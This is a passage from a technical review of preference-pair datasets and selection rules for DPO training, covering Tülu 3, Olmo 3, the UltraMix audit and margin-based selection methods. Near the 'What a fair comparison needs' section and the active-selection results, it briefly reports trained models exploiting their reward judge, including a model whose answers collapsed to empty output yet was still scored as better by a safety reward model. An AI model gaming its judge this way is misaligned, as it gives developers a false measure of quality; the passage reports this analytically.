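| UltraFeedback, without the TruthfulQA questions | 41,635 | yes | yes |
| WildChat, already used in SFT | 17,207 | yes | yes |
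| WildChat, not used in SFT | 82,783 | no | yes |
| WildChat, containing constraints | 10,792 | yes | yes |
| Written for invented personas, with constraints | 19,890 | yes | no |

On-policy pairs make up 7% of the 8B mix, close to the 10% that was enough for the full gain in Pan and colleagues' experiment. The persona pairs needed no judge, because GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one of its constraints, and a response to the easier prompt became the rejected response to the original.

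The developers tested the pairs with added constraints by generating more than 66,000 further pairs and having a program check whether each chosen response met its constraints. Only about 26,000 did, so roughly 60% of the responses that GPT-4o had picked as the best of four still broke an instruction. Yet adding the 26,000 verified pairs raised IFEval by only one point and slightly lowered the average score, so the final mix uses unverified pairs. A model can still learn from a pair whose chosen response breaks one constraint if the rejected response is worse.

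### New prompts, repeated prompts and judges

*Tulu 3* reports that scores on several benchmarks rose as the developers added pairs with new prompts, but that making more pairs from the same prompts did not help. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, which allow six pairs. A pool of 383,000 pairs, nearly all the possible ones, did about as well on average as a pool with one pair per prompt, and slightly worse on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and the reading test DROP. This is much stronger evidence than Feng and Yang's experiment with sonnets. It also suggests that longer training alone doesn't explain the benefit of new prompts, since the repeated prompts also added many training steps.

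The evidence is less clear on whether to reuse prompts the model has already seen during SFT. In one comparison, 100,000 unused prompts gave slightly better results than 100,000 reused ones. But adding only the reused prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, gave a better average than adding both reused and unused ones.

Changing the judge had less effect than changing the pool. Five language models labelled the same 10,000 sets of UltraFeedback responses, and the models trained on their labels had average scores ranging from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The final mixes beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8B model and 3.3 on the 70B model. The developers suspect that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from weaker models. Keeping the prompts of existing datasets but generating new responses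 and labels also gave better results than the original pairs.

Pairs aimed at one skill did not reliably improve it. The developers made persona pairs for mathematics, code and instruction-following, but only the instruction-following pairs raised their target benchmark, and the developers left out the other two kinds. In their mixing experiments, 14 candidate mixes had average scores between 60.5 and 62.3. The mix they chose for the 8B model averaged 61.99, slightly below the same mix without persona pairs, and they accepted the lower average for a better IFEval score. These gaps are so small that the order of closely ranked mixes could be noise.

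### Two kinds of pair in Olmo 3

Olmo 3, documented in December 2025, comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The Think pool consists entirely of delta-learning pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, and both kinds of response include the model's reasoning. The developers used these pairs partly because too few open reasoning models existed to supply the variety that a judged pool needs. They filtered only the chosen responses, since an error in a rejected response may make the contrast more useful.

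The Instruct pool holds about 260,000 pairs of three kinds. Some are delta-learning pairs from the same two Qwen models with reasoning switched off. For others, GPT-4.1 judged responses from several models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations that the developers made by extending prompts from the Tülu 3 pool. A model wrote follow-up requests for half of these and, for the other half, related questions or paraphrases to serve as earlier turns. The two versions of each conversation differ only in the last reply, so the label applies only to that reply. The chosen reply came from a stronger model than the rejected one, either GPT-4o over GPT-3.5 or Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B.

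At first, the judged pairs were no better than the old OLMo 2 pool, even though the developers had replaced the judge and generators from their earlier pipeline with better models. They concluded that the new generators were all so good that the two responses in a pair barely differed. They then included responses from weaker models for every prompt, and used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one instead of picking it at random. The table gives scores for a 7-billion-parameter development model. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

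| Preference pairs | Average of nine | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 pool | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Judged, better judge and generators | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| Judged, weak models always included | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| Judged, lowest score also rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
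| Delta-learning only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Delta-learning and judged | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The developers kept both kinds of pairs because delta-learning pairs were better for mathematics and judged pairs were better for following instructions. The combination did about as well as the better source on each. Its 2.8-point lead over delta-learning alone is less secure than it looks, because about two-thirds of it comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where the combination scored 13 points above either source. On the other eight benchmarks, the average lead is one point.

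Using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one did harm in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, but they picked it from hundreds of samples from a single model. The lowest score among a handful of responses is much less extreme.

Both sources also favoured long answers. The chosen response was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and more than 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs. The developers therefore kept chat and multi-turn pairs only if the two responses differed by at most 100 tokens. This made the trained model more concise but lowered its scores on mathematics benchmarks, where longer answers help. After reinforcement learning, however, the concise model performed better. The developers suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens that the 7B model could write in that stage.

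The best number of pairs varied widely between tasks. With delta-learning pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic's logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the 2024 AIME competition problems were still improving when the other two began to fall. Including more code prompts lowered code scores; persona code pairs had also failed in Tülu 3. The developers eventually compared nine hand-made prompt mixes.

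### What DPO added before reinforcement learning

Later training might erase or duplicate the effects of DPO, so the Olmo 3 developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model both with and without a DPO stage first.

| Training stages | Average of ten | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
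| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO's gain was 2.6 points by itself and 2.2 points after reinforcement learning. DPO slightly lowered the IFEval score, but reinforcement learning more than made up for the drop. These are single runs, and the model with both stages also had more training in total. In a separate test on a similar model, though, more training of another kind did not produce the same gain. Continued SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

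The DPO model also solved more AIME problems when it had up to 32 attempts at each. If DPO had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, the gain should have shrunk as the number of attempts grew. The developers take this as a sign that DPO extended what the model could do and so gave reinforcement learning a better starting point.

DPO changed the Instruct models far more. On the 32B version, it raised AlpacaEval 2 from 42.2 to 69.7 and AIME 2024 from 12.7 to 35.2. Reinforcement learning then lowered AlpacaEval 2 to 59.8 and raised AIME 2024 to 67.8. Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the chosen responses, scores 27.9 on AIME 2024 with reasoning switched off, less than the DPO model. This is further evidence that the quality of the chosen responses doesn't strictly limit how good the trained model can become. But the Instruct model had started from the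 SFT version of Olmo 3 Think, which solves most AIME problems when it can reason at length, and DPO may have restored some of that ability.

Like Olmo 3, the recent open models SmolLM3 and Limite 1B (2026) had a DPO stage. *Olmo 3* lists SmolLM3 as a reasoning model trained with SFT and DPO but without reinforcement learning.

*When Data is the Algorithm* notes that most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs, often because of licences or intellectual property. It describes these hidden pools as vast but cites no laboratory's own account of them. Without the pairs, outsiders cannot audit these pools to check who wrote the responses, who ranked them, or how much weight each source had.

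### Five open datasets in one set-up

The largest such audit, by Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, covered five open datasets: the Tülu 3 8B pool, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, the ORPO mix and Code-Preference-Pairs. HelpSteer2 has human ratings of each response, which the auditors averaged to decide which response to label as preferred. The ORPO mix collects high-scoring pairs from several other datasets. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the rejected response was made by inserting bugs into a working program.

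Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, keeping each model's settings the same across datasets. They tested the trained models on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction-following. To annotate every pair, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to sort the prompts by task and rate their difficulty and clarity, and the reward model FsfairX to score both responses.

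In four of the five datasets, the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on Code-Preference-Pairs, where a bug often makes the worse response easy to spot. The auditors then removed the pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the label and retrained two of the models. The table gives averages over the 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, filtered | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen, filtered |
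|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 50.09 | – | 56.55 | – |
| Tülu 3 | 272,898 | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | about 55,000 | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

Before filtering, the Tülu 3 pool gave the best average for all eight models. The ORPO mix came second for seven of them according to the individual benchmark scores, though the paper's summary table swaps the ORPO and UltraFeedback averages for six models. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on the programming test HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7, the highest of any dataset, but lowered its score on the ARC-Challenge science questions from 55.0 to 45.1.

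The ranking reflects the size of each dataset as well as its quality. The auditors trained most models for one epoch in batches of 128, or about 2,130 steps on the Tülu 3 pool and 83 on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 may be a weak dataset, since the reward model gave similar scores to the two responses in many of its pairs, but a model can't learn much from any dataset in 83 steps.

### What a disagreement means

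When the reward model disagrees with a label, the reward model may be the one that is wrong. Suppose 90% of the labels in a pool are correct, the reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and their errors are independent. They then agree on 74 pairs in every 100, which is within the range the audit found. Of the 26 disagreements, 18 are mistakes by the reward model and only 8 are wrong labels. Perfect labels and a reward model with 74% accuracy would give the same agreement rate.

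Filtering can still help in such a case. Removing all 26 pairs leaves 74, of which 72 have correct labels, so label accuracy rises from 90% to 97% even though most of the discarded labels were right. This fits the finding that filtering raised the average for all five datasets on both models. However, the audit lacks a run with the same number of pairs removed at random. Olmo 3's scores peaked at different pool sizes for different tasks, so a smaller pool might have done better on some benchmarks regardless of which pairs were removed.

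Many disagreements are probably near-ties, because GPT-4 often gave two UltraFeedback responses the same score and the choice between them was then arbitrary. The reward model is also not fully independent of the labels it checks, because its training data included UltraFeedback. If it shares a bias with GPT-4, such as favouring long answers, the two will agree on some pairs where both are wrong. Djuhera and colleagues rescored two datasets with a second reward model, Skywork, and found a similar spread of score differences, but the two reward models may have disagreed with the labels on different pairs.

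### Building UltraMix

The auditors used their annotations to build a new pool, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They first kept only pairs whose prompt was rated good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and whose chosen response the reward model also preferred. They then dropped the quarter of each dataset with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. They kept only the top fifth of the code dataset so that code would not dominate. After they removed duplicate prompts, 170,000 pairs remained.

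On Llama, this pool averaged 54.16, barely above the 53.96 of the much larger Tülu 3 pool. It scored more than four points higher on both TruthfulQA and BIG-Bench Hard but lower on nine of the other 12 benchmarks, including HumanEval, MATH and IFEval. In response, the auditors added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, requiring only that the reward model's ranking match the label. They then added 3,000 pairs on information-seeking and reasoning, with prompts rated only "average" but high-scoring chosen responses.

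| Pool | Pairs | Share from Tülu 3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 272,898 | 100% | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Tülu 3, disagreements removed | 70–80% of these | 100% | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, first filter | 170,000 | 68% | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With mathematics and code added | 187,000 | 76% | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With instruction-following added | 190,000 | 81% | 56.04 | 62.05 |

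The final pool, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's and beat it on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Each addition also improved all eight, so the gains are unlikely to be noise. But removing the disagreements from the Tülu 3 pool had already produced almost half of the gain on Llama and over a third on Qwen. UltraMix is largely a cleaned version of Tülu 3, as its makers say.

The last step also changed more of the pool than the net 3,000 pairs it added. Going by each source's share, the pool gained roughly 12,000 Tülu 3 pairs and lost about 9,000 from UltraFeedback. Removing duplicates may explain the exchange, since the two datasets share many prompts. The 0.68-point gain on Llama therefore can't be credited to 3,000 instruction-following pairs alone.

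### Why the first filter cost some skills

The prompt rating measures whether a request is clear and specific. Filtering by this rating can discard useful pairs, because a model can learn something useful from the difference between two responses even when the request is vague. When the auditors filtered the combined datasets by prompt rating alone, Llama averaged 53.29 and Qwen 58.18, both lower than with the unfiltered Tülu 3 pool. Qwen scored 71.5 on GSM8K and 73.8 on HumanEval, compared with 76.8 and 80.5 with Tülu 3.

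The cut-off on the chosen response's reward raises a different problem, because raw scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model need not be comparable between prompts. If the model tends to score short factual answers lower than long explanations, dropping the lowest quarter removes factual questions even when their answers are good. Applying the cut-off separately within each type of task would reduce this risk.

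The auditors blame the balance of tasks. They argue that the first filter removed too many information-seeking and reasoning pairs, which help with instruction-following across many benchmarks, and that skill in mathematics and code depends more on the number of pairs than on their share of the pool. This is hard to test because the paper gives two incompatible breakdowns of the Tülu 3 pool.

| | Main table | Text and appendix |
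|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking, Tülu 3 | 48.6% | 38.3% |
| Information-seeking, first UltraMix | 28.5% | 31.4% |
| Mathematics, Tülu 3 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| Mathematics, first UltraMix | 24.8% | 18.6% |

Information-seeking falls in both breakdowns, by 20 points in one and 7 in the other. They differ on whether the number of mathematics pairs rose or fell, but under neither can that number fully explain the MATH scores. In the main table, the first filter almost tripled the number, from about 14,000 to 42,000, yet Llama's MATH score fell. In the appendix, the number dropped from about 46,000 to 32,000, which fits the fall on Llama but not the rise of more than four points on Qwen. The final UltraMix, which has about 36,000 mathematics pairs by the appendix's count, beat Tülu 3 on MATH with both models.

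UltraMix's largest gain over Tülu 3 on Llama was 6.5 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions are part of the original UltraFeedback. Leaked questions are probably not the main cause of the gain, because the Tülu 3 developers had removed them from their pool, and filtering that pool alone still raised the TruthfulQA score from 56.8 to 61.3.

The auditors chose the additions after seeing which benchmark scores had fallen, then measured the improvement on the same benchmarks. The recipe still seems to carry over to other models, since six of the eight models played no part in the main analysis. But it is unclear whether it carries over to other tasks, particularly conversation and safety, which none of the 14 benchmarks measures directly.

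## Comparisons of rules for selecting and cleaning pairs

UltraMix was built with several filters, but other researchers have looked for a single score that ranks every pair in a pool, so that a developer can keep the top tenth or the top half and drop the rest. Some of these rules keep pairs whose responses clearly differ in quality, while others keep pairs that a trained model can barely tell apart. Both kinds have beaten training on the whole pool.

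### What each rule computes

The simplest rule ranks pairs by quality gap and keeps those with the largest gaps. It requires no extra scoring when the pool already includes scores, as UltraFeedback does.

Another family of rules uses the reward margin, which comes from a model already trained with DPO and needs no outside judge. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They argue that a pair's gradient weight shrinks as its margin grows, so pairs with small margins can still contribute the most to training. They rank by signed value, so the rule selects pairs with negative margins first (−3 before 0, for example), even though their argument sets negative margins aside as undesirable.

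Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure how difficult each pair is for the model they want to train. They split the pool in half at random, train the model with DPO on each half, and compute the DPO loss on the other half. They do this three times and average each pair's losses. Their method, Selective DPO, drops the pairs with the highest average loss. Since the loss is −log σ(margin), a high loss means a small or negative margin. Gao and colleagues therefore discard the kind of pair that Qi and colleagues keep, although the two teams compute the margins with different models.

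A pair's influence is an estimate of how much a training step on that pair would lower the loss on a separate validation set. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute it as the dot product of the pair's gradient and the average gradient over the validation pairs. A large value means both gradients push the parameters the same way. The researchers keep pairs whose influence is in the middle of the range.

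Other rules combine several quantities. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, turn the quality gap and the reward margin into two probabilities that the label is right, p₁ and p₂, by placing each on a linear scale from 0 to 1. Treating the two sources as independent, they then rank pairs by

p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, instead score how far a pair's reward margin still falls short of its quality gap. Huang and Goyal propose DCRM, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

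DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1).

Here r is the quality gap, e is the edit distance in tokens between the responses, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. DCRM is high when two responses differ clearly in quality but little in wording or log-probability.

### Four pairs, six orders

Consider four pairs, with "distance" standing for e + p:

- Pair A has a clear difference that the model has already learned. Its quality gap is 2, its reward margin 2.5 and its distance 499.
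- Pair B has the largest quality gap, 3, but the model ranks it slightly wrongly, with a margin of −0.5. Its distance is 799.
- Pair C differs by one short correction. Its quality gap is 0.5, its margin 0.2 and its distance 49.
- Pair D probably has the wrong label. Its quality gap is −1, its margin −1.5 and its distance 399.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large quality gap | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 | B, A, C, D |
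| Small reward margin (Qi and colleagues) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −1.5 | D, B, C, A |
| Low held-out loss (Gao and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 1.70 | A, C, B, D |
| Combined probability (Deng and colleagues), scales from −4 to 4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.21 | A, B, C, D |
| DCRM, times 1,000 (Huang and Goyal) | 0.76 | 0.57 | 2.45 | −0.58 | C, A, B, D |
| Quality gap × σ(−margin) | 0.15 | 1.87 | 0.23 | −0.82 | B, C, A, D |

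Depending on the rule, a developer who kept two of the four pairs would keep A and B, A and C, B and C, or B and D. Only the small-margin rule keeps the pair with the doubtful label, and it ranks that pair first. The score in the last row comes from an analysis of the value of one DPO step, and that analysis helps explain the conflicting results below.

### What a fair comparison needs

Tests of a selection rule should compare the selected subset with a random subset of the same size, as well as with the whole pool. Qi and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 19.6 after training on a random tenth of the Skywork pool, and 18.1 after training on all of it. On that pool, a rule that did no better than random selection would still have appeared to beat training on the whole pool.

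Comparisons also need several random seeds. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same procedure, run on Llama-3.2-3B with three seeds, had an average win rate of 74% with a standard deviation of 39 points, because some runs collapsed.

Finally, the judge that measures the result should not be the one that labelled or selected the pairs. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B was trained on labels from a safety reward model called Beaver. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, but Beaver scored the trained model above the starting model more than 70% of the time, presumably because it rated empty answers as safe.

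### Head-to-head results on fixed pools

Qi and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on four pools, taking the margins from a different Llama 3 model that had already been trained with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SHP has human preferences, and the other three pools are synthetic.

| Pool | Pairs | Whole pool | Random 10% | Smallest margins, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
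| SHP | 385,000 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

The rule beat a random tenth on all four pools, by 1.1 points on average. The lead is small, but its consistency is some evidence that the rule helps. The starting model scored only 2.6 here, against 12 to 13 in the experiments of Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues, so the absolute scores aren't comparable. On Skywork, computing the margins and training on the subset took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on the full pool, but the 83 minutes exclude the time needed to produce the model that supplied the margins.

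Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs. Accuracy on reasoning comparisons fell sharply, from 83.5% with all of Skywork to 61.4% with the selected tenth, compared with 63.4% for a random tenth. Overall accuracy was 75.9% with the selected tenth, 73.0% with the longest tenth and 71.9% with a random tenth, so length could account for perhaps a quarter of the rule's advantage over random selection.

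Gao and colleagues report larger gains from the opposite choice. They trained four SFT models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using three seeds. Including the difficult half of the pool lowered the win rate, as judged by a reward model, by an average of 9.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, Selective DPO beat ordinary DPO by 9% to 16%. The order of training made little difference once the hard pairs were removed. The method first trains six models on half the pool each, which takes three times the computation of one ordinary run, and only then begins the final training.

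They argue that overly difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. The best evidence for this is an experiment in which they sorted a cleaner pool of 7,000 pairs from easy to difficult and trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on it. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%.

They also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs to test whether these pairs were simply mislabelled. Results did not improve. This test can rule out only that most of those labels were wrong, because if 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong.

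Deng and colleagues kept only the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs with both a large quality gap and a large reward margin. Training on these pairs instead of the whole pool raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3 to 8 points across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They computed the margins with small models trained on a small random sample, since the margins of 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models agreed closely. When they applied the rule to fresh pairs in iterative DPO, training on a quarter of them gave a gain of about 3%.

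### Small gaps with a different loss

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that discarding close pairs wastes them. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a rating gap of less than one point. When Pang and colleagues ran DPO on 5,000 random pairs from each of three rating-gap tiers, win rates fell as the gap narrowed. But the tiers probably also differed in the quality of their chosen responses. On a five-point scale, a gap of three points is possible only if the chosen response scores at least 4, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than the gap.

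Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, sorts pairs by the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, largest first. It runs DPO on all but the closest pairs, then SFT on only the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387. SFT directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response, so it avoids the likelihood displacement that very similar pairs can cause. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge the results for a Llama-3-8B model.

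| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO, gaps under 0.5 moved to SFT | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| MixDPO, gaps under 1 moved to SFT | 6.5 | 25.5 | – |
| MixDPO, gaps under 1.5 moved to SFT | 3.8 | 2.6 | – |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard. Its results also depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 put the length-controlled score below that of ordinary DPO, and Pang and colleagues compared thresholds on the same benchmark that shows the gain. The most useful comparison is with a version that stops training before the SFT stage, which amounts to discarding the close pairs. Adding the SFT stage notably raised the length-controlled win rate, so the chosen responses in close pairs seem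 to contain something worth imitating. The selective baseline may have been poorly tuned, since it scored 3.3 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 19.5 for DPO, a far larger shortfall than its developers' results would suggest.

### Why opposite rules can both report gains

Part of the conflict is over wording, because papers use "margin" for both the quality gap and the reward margin. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two on UltraFeedback. A pair such as B in the example has a large quality gap and a small reward margin, so it can be kept both by rules that favour large quality gaps and by rules that favour small reward margins.

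An analysis by Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, shows how the two quantities fit together. They ask how much one DPO step on a pair raises the expected score from an outside judge. If the gradients of the two responses are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, and the policy is still close to the model that wrote the responses, the answer is roughly proportional to

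σ(−reward margin) × quality gap.

The best pairs have a large quality gap that the policy has not yet learned. At the start of training every margin is zero, so only the quality gap matters. Later, pairs the policy already ranks confidently become less useful, however large their quality gaps. Jin and colleagues describe the first factor as favouring confident preferences, but it shrinks as the margin grows.

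This doesn't settle the disagreement between Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, who both rank pairs by reward margin. A small or negative margin can mean that the policy hasn't yet learned a real difference, or that the responses are nearly tied or the label is wrong. If every small-margin pair has a true quality gap of 2 when its label is right and −2 when it is wrong, and 90% of the labels are right, the average gap is 1.6 and the pairs are worth keeping. If only half the labels are right, the average gap is zero. Which rule is better therefore depends on how noisy the small-margin pairs are.

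It may also depend on the policy. Qi and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, while Gao and colleagues used models with a simpler SFT stage. If more capable models benefit from harder pairs, as the Qwen experiment suggests, Tülu, as the stronger starting model, could tolerate pairs that harmed the others. The two gains also have different baselines. Qi and colleagues' clearest result is a lead of about one point over a random tenth of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues' headline figure is a lead over the full pool.

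### Whether a pair's value depends on the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that no ranking of pairs can suit every model. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, divided the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately. Training on the lowest-influence third made the models worse at ranking held-out pairs. Training on the highest third lowered the held-out loss at first and then raised it, while the average margin kept rising. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which a few pairs gained very large margins while the margins of many others fell. Only the middle third steadily improved both the held-out loss and the average margin.

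Computing exact influence for these 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues built a substitute that takes five minutes. They train a second copy of the model on the validation set and measure how much lower each pair's loss is under that copy. They keep pairs for which both this difference and the reward margin fall in the middle range.

The table gives length-controlled win rates against each SFT model on AlpacaEval, after DPO on UltraFeedback. For each model, all the selected subsets are the same size.

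| Model | Share kept | Whole pool | Random | GPT-4 scores | Reward model | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

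The new rule beat random subsets of the same size by 7 to 12 points, the strongest result for any rule here. The pairs it dropped were poor training data on their own, giving Llama a win rate of 61.2. Huang and colleagues' score, which also uses the model's own margins, nearly matched the new rule on Llama, at 80.9, but fell well short of it on Qwen, at 71.1.

The claim about models has weaker support. The selected sets overlapped less between model families than within the Pythia family, but low overlap doesn't show that one model's best pairs would harm another. Other experiments suggest that difficulty carries over fairly well from one model to another. Gao and colleagues found that models from 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 test pairs in similar orders, and Qi and colleagues got similar reward models whether they calculated the margins with Llama, Gemma or Tülu models. The order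 of pairs by difficulty may be largely the same across models, even if models differ in how difficult a pair they can learn from.

### Results for DCRM

Huang and Goyal compared the average DCRM of many pools with the AlpacaEval gain from training on them. The correlation was 0.59, slightly stronger than for edit distance (−0.51), probability difference (−0.55) or quality gap (0.43) alone. The quality gaps (r) in their data averaged only about 0.03. At that size σ(r) − 0.5 is almost exactly r/4, so DCRM was in effect the quality gap divided by distance.

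They then used DCRM to pick one pair per prompt from existing responses. The usual rule picks the pair with the largest quality gap. Both rules give pools of the same size, which makes this comparison cleaner than most.

| Model trained | Source of responses | Largest quality gap | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Its own | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 17.4 |
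| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Its own | 22.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 19.4 | 21.7 |

AlpacaEval scores rose by about two points in three cases but not in the fourth, where Huang and Goyal suspect that Llama 2's responses were already very similar. Removing the quality gap from the formula cut the score for Llama 2's own responses to 14.8, so picking similar pairs without considering quality does not work. Removing edit distance raised the AlpacaEval score to 24.0 but lowered Arena-Hard from 16.1 to 14.6, so the best form of the denominator is uncertain.

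### Active selection against random choice

In online DPO, the policy writes new responses throughout training, and a developer pays for each pair a judge labels. Active selection is meant to pick the pairs most worth labelling. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs whose implicit rewards differ most. They compared it with picking the same number of pairs at random.

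The table averages their harmlessness results over Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B, with three seeds each. Win rates are against the SFT model, and the last two columns give the percentage-point change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

| Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (weak reward model) | 83.5 | 96.9 | −9.7 | −1.1 |
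| Beaver (safety reward model) | 67.1 | 74.6 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| Skywork (strong reward model) | 70.5 | 69.0 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.7 | 70.0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

Active selection looks better with the two weaker judges, mainly because some of the random runs collapsed. With the stronger judges, no runs collapsed and random choice had the higher average win rate. The clearest difference was on Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-5-mini, where random choice had a win rate of 85% and active selection 66%, with standard deviations of about one point. Each round of labelling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice.

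The same judge labelled the pairs and measured the win rates, so a high win rate may partly reflect exploitation of that judge, especially for DeBERTa. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They suggest that it failed because responses fresh from the policy are already informative, which leaves selection little to improve. A fixed pool from many sources contains more ties, errors and outdated responses, so the result doesn't directly apply to the rules above.

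### What wrong labels do

Reversing a pair's label changes its margin from m to −m. This raises the pair's loss by m and changes its gradient weight from σ(−m) to σ(m). At the start of training, all weights are equal, so each reversed pair cancels one similar pair with a correct label. If a share ε of the labels is reversed, the net push towards the better responses falls to 1 − 2ε of its full strength. This is 80% when 10% of the labels are reversed and 40% when 30% are reversed.

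As the policy learns, reversed pairs offset more of what the correct pairs contribute. At a margin of 2, a correct pair has a weight of 0.12 and a reversed one 0.88. With 10% of the labels wrong, the correct pairs contribute 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.11 and the reversed ones 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.09. The two contributions cancel at a margin of ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

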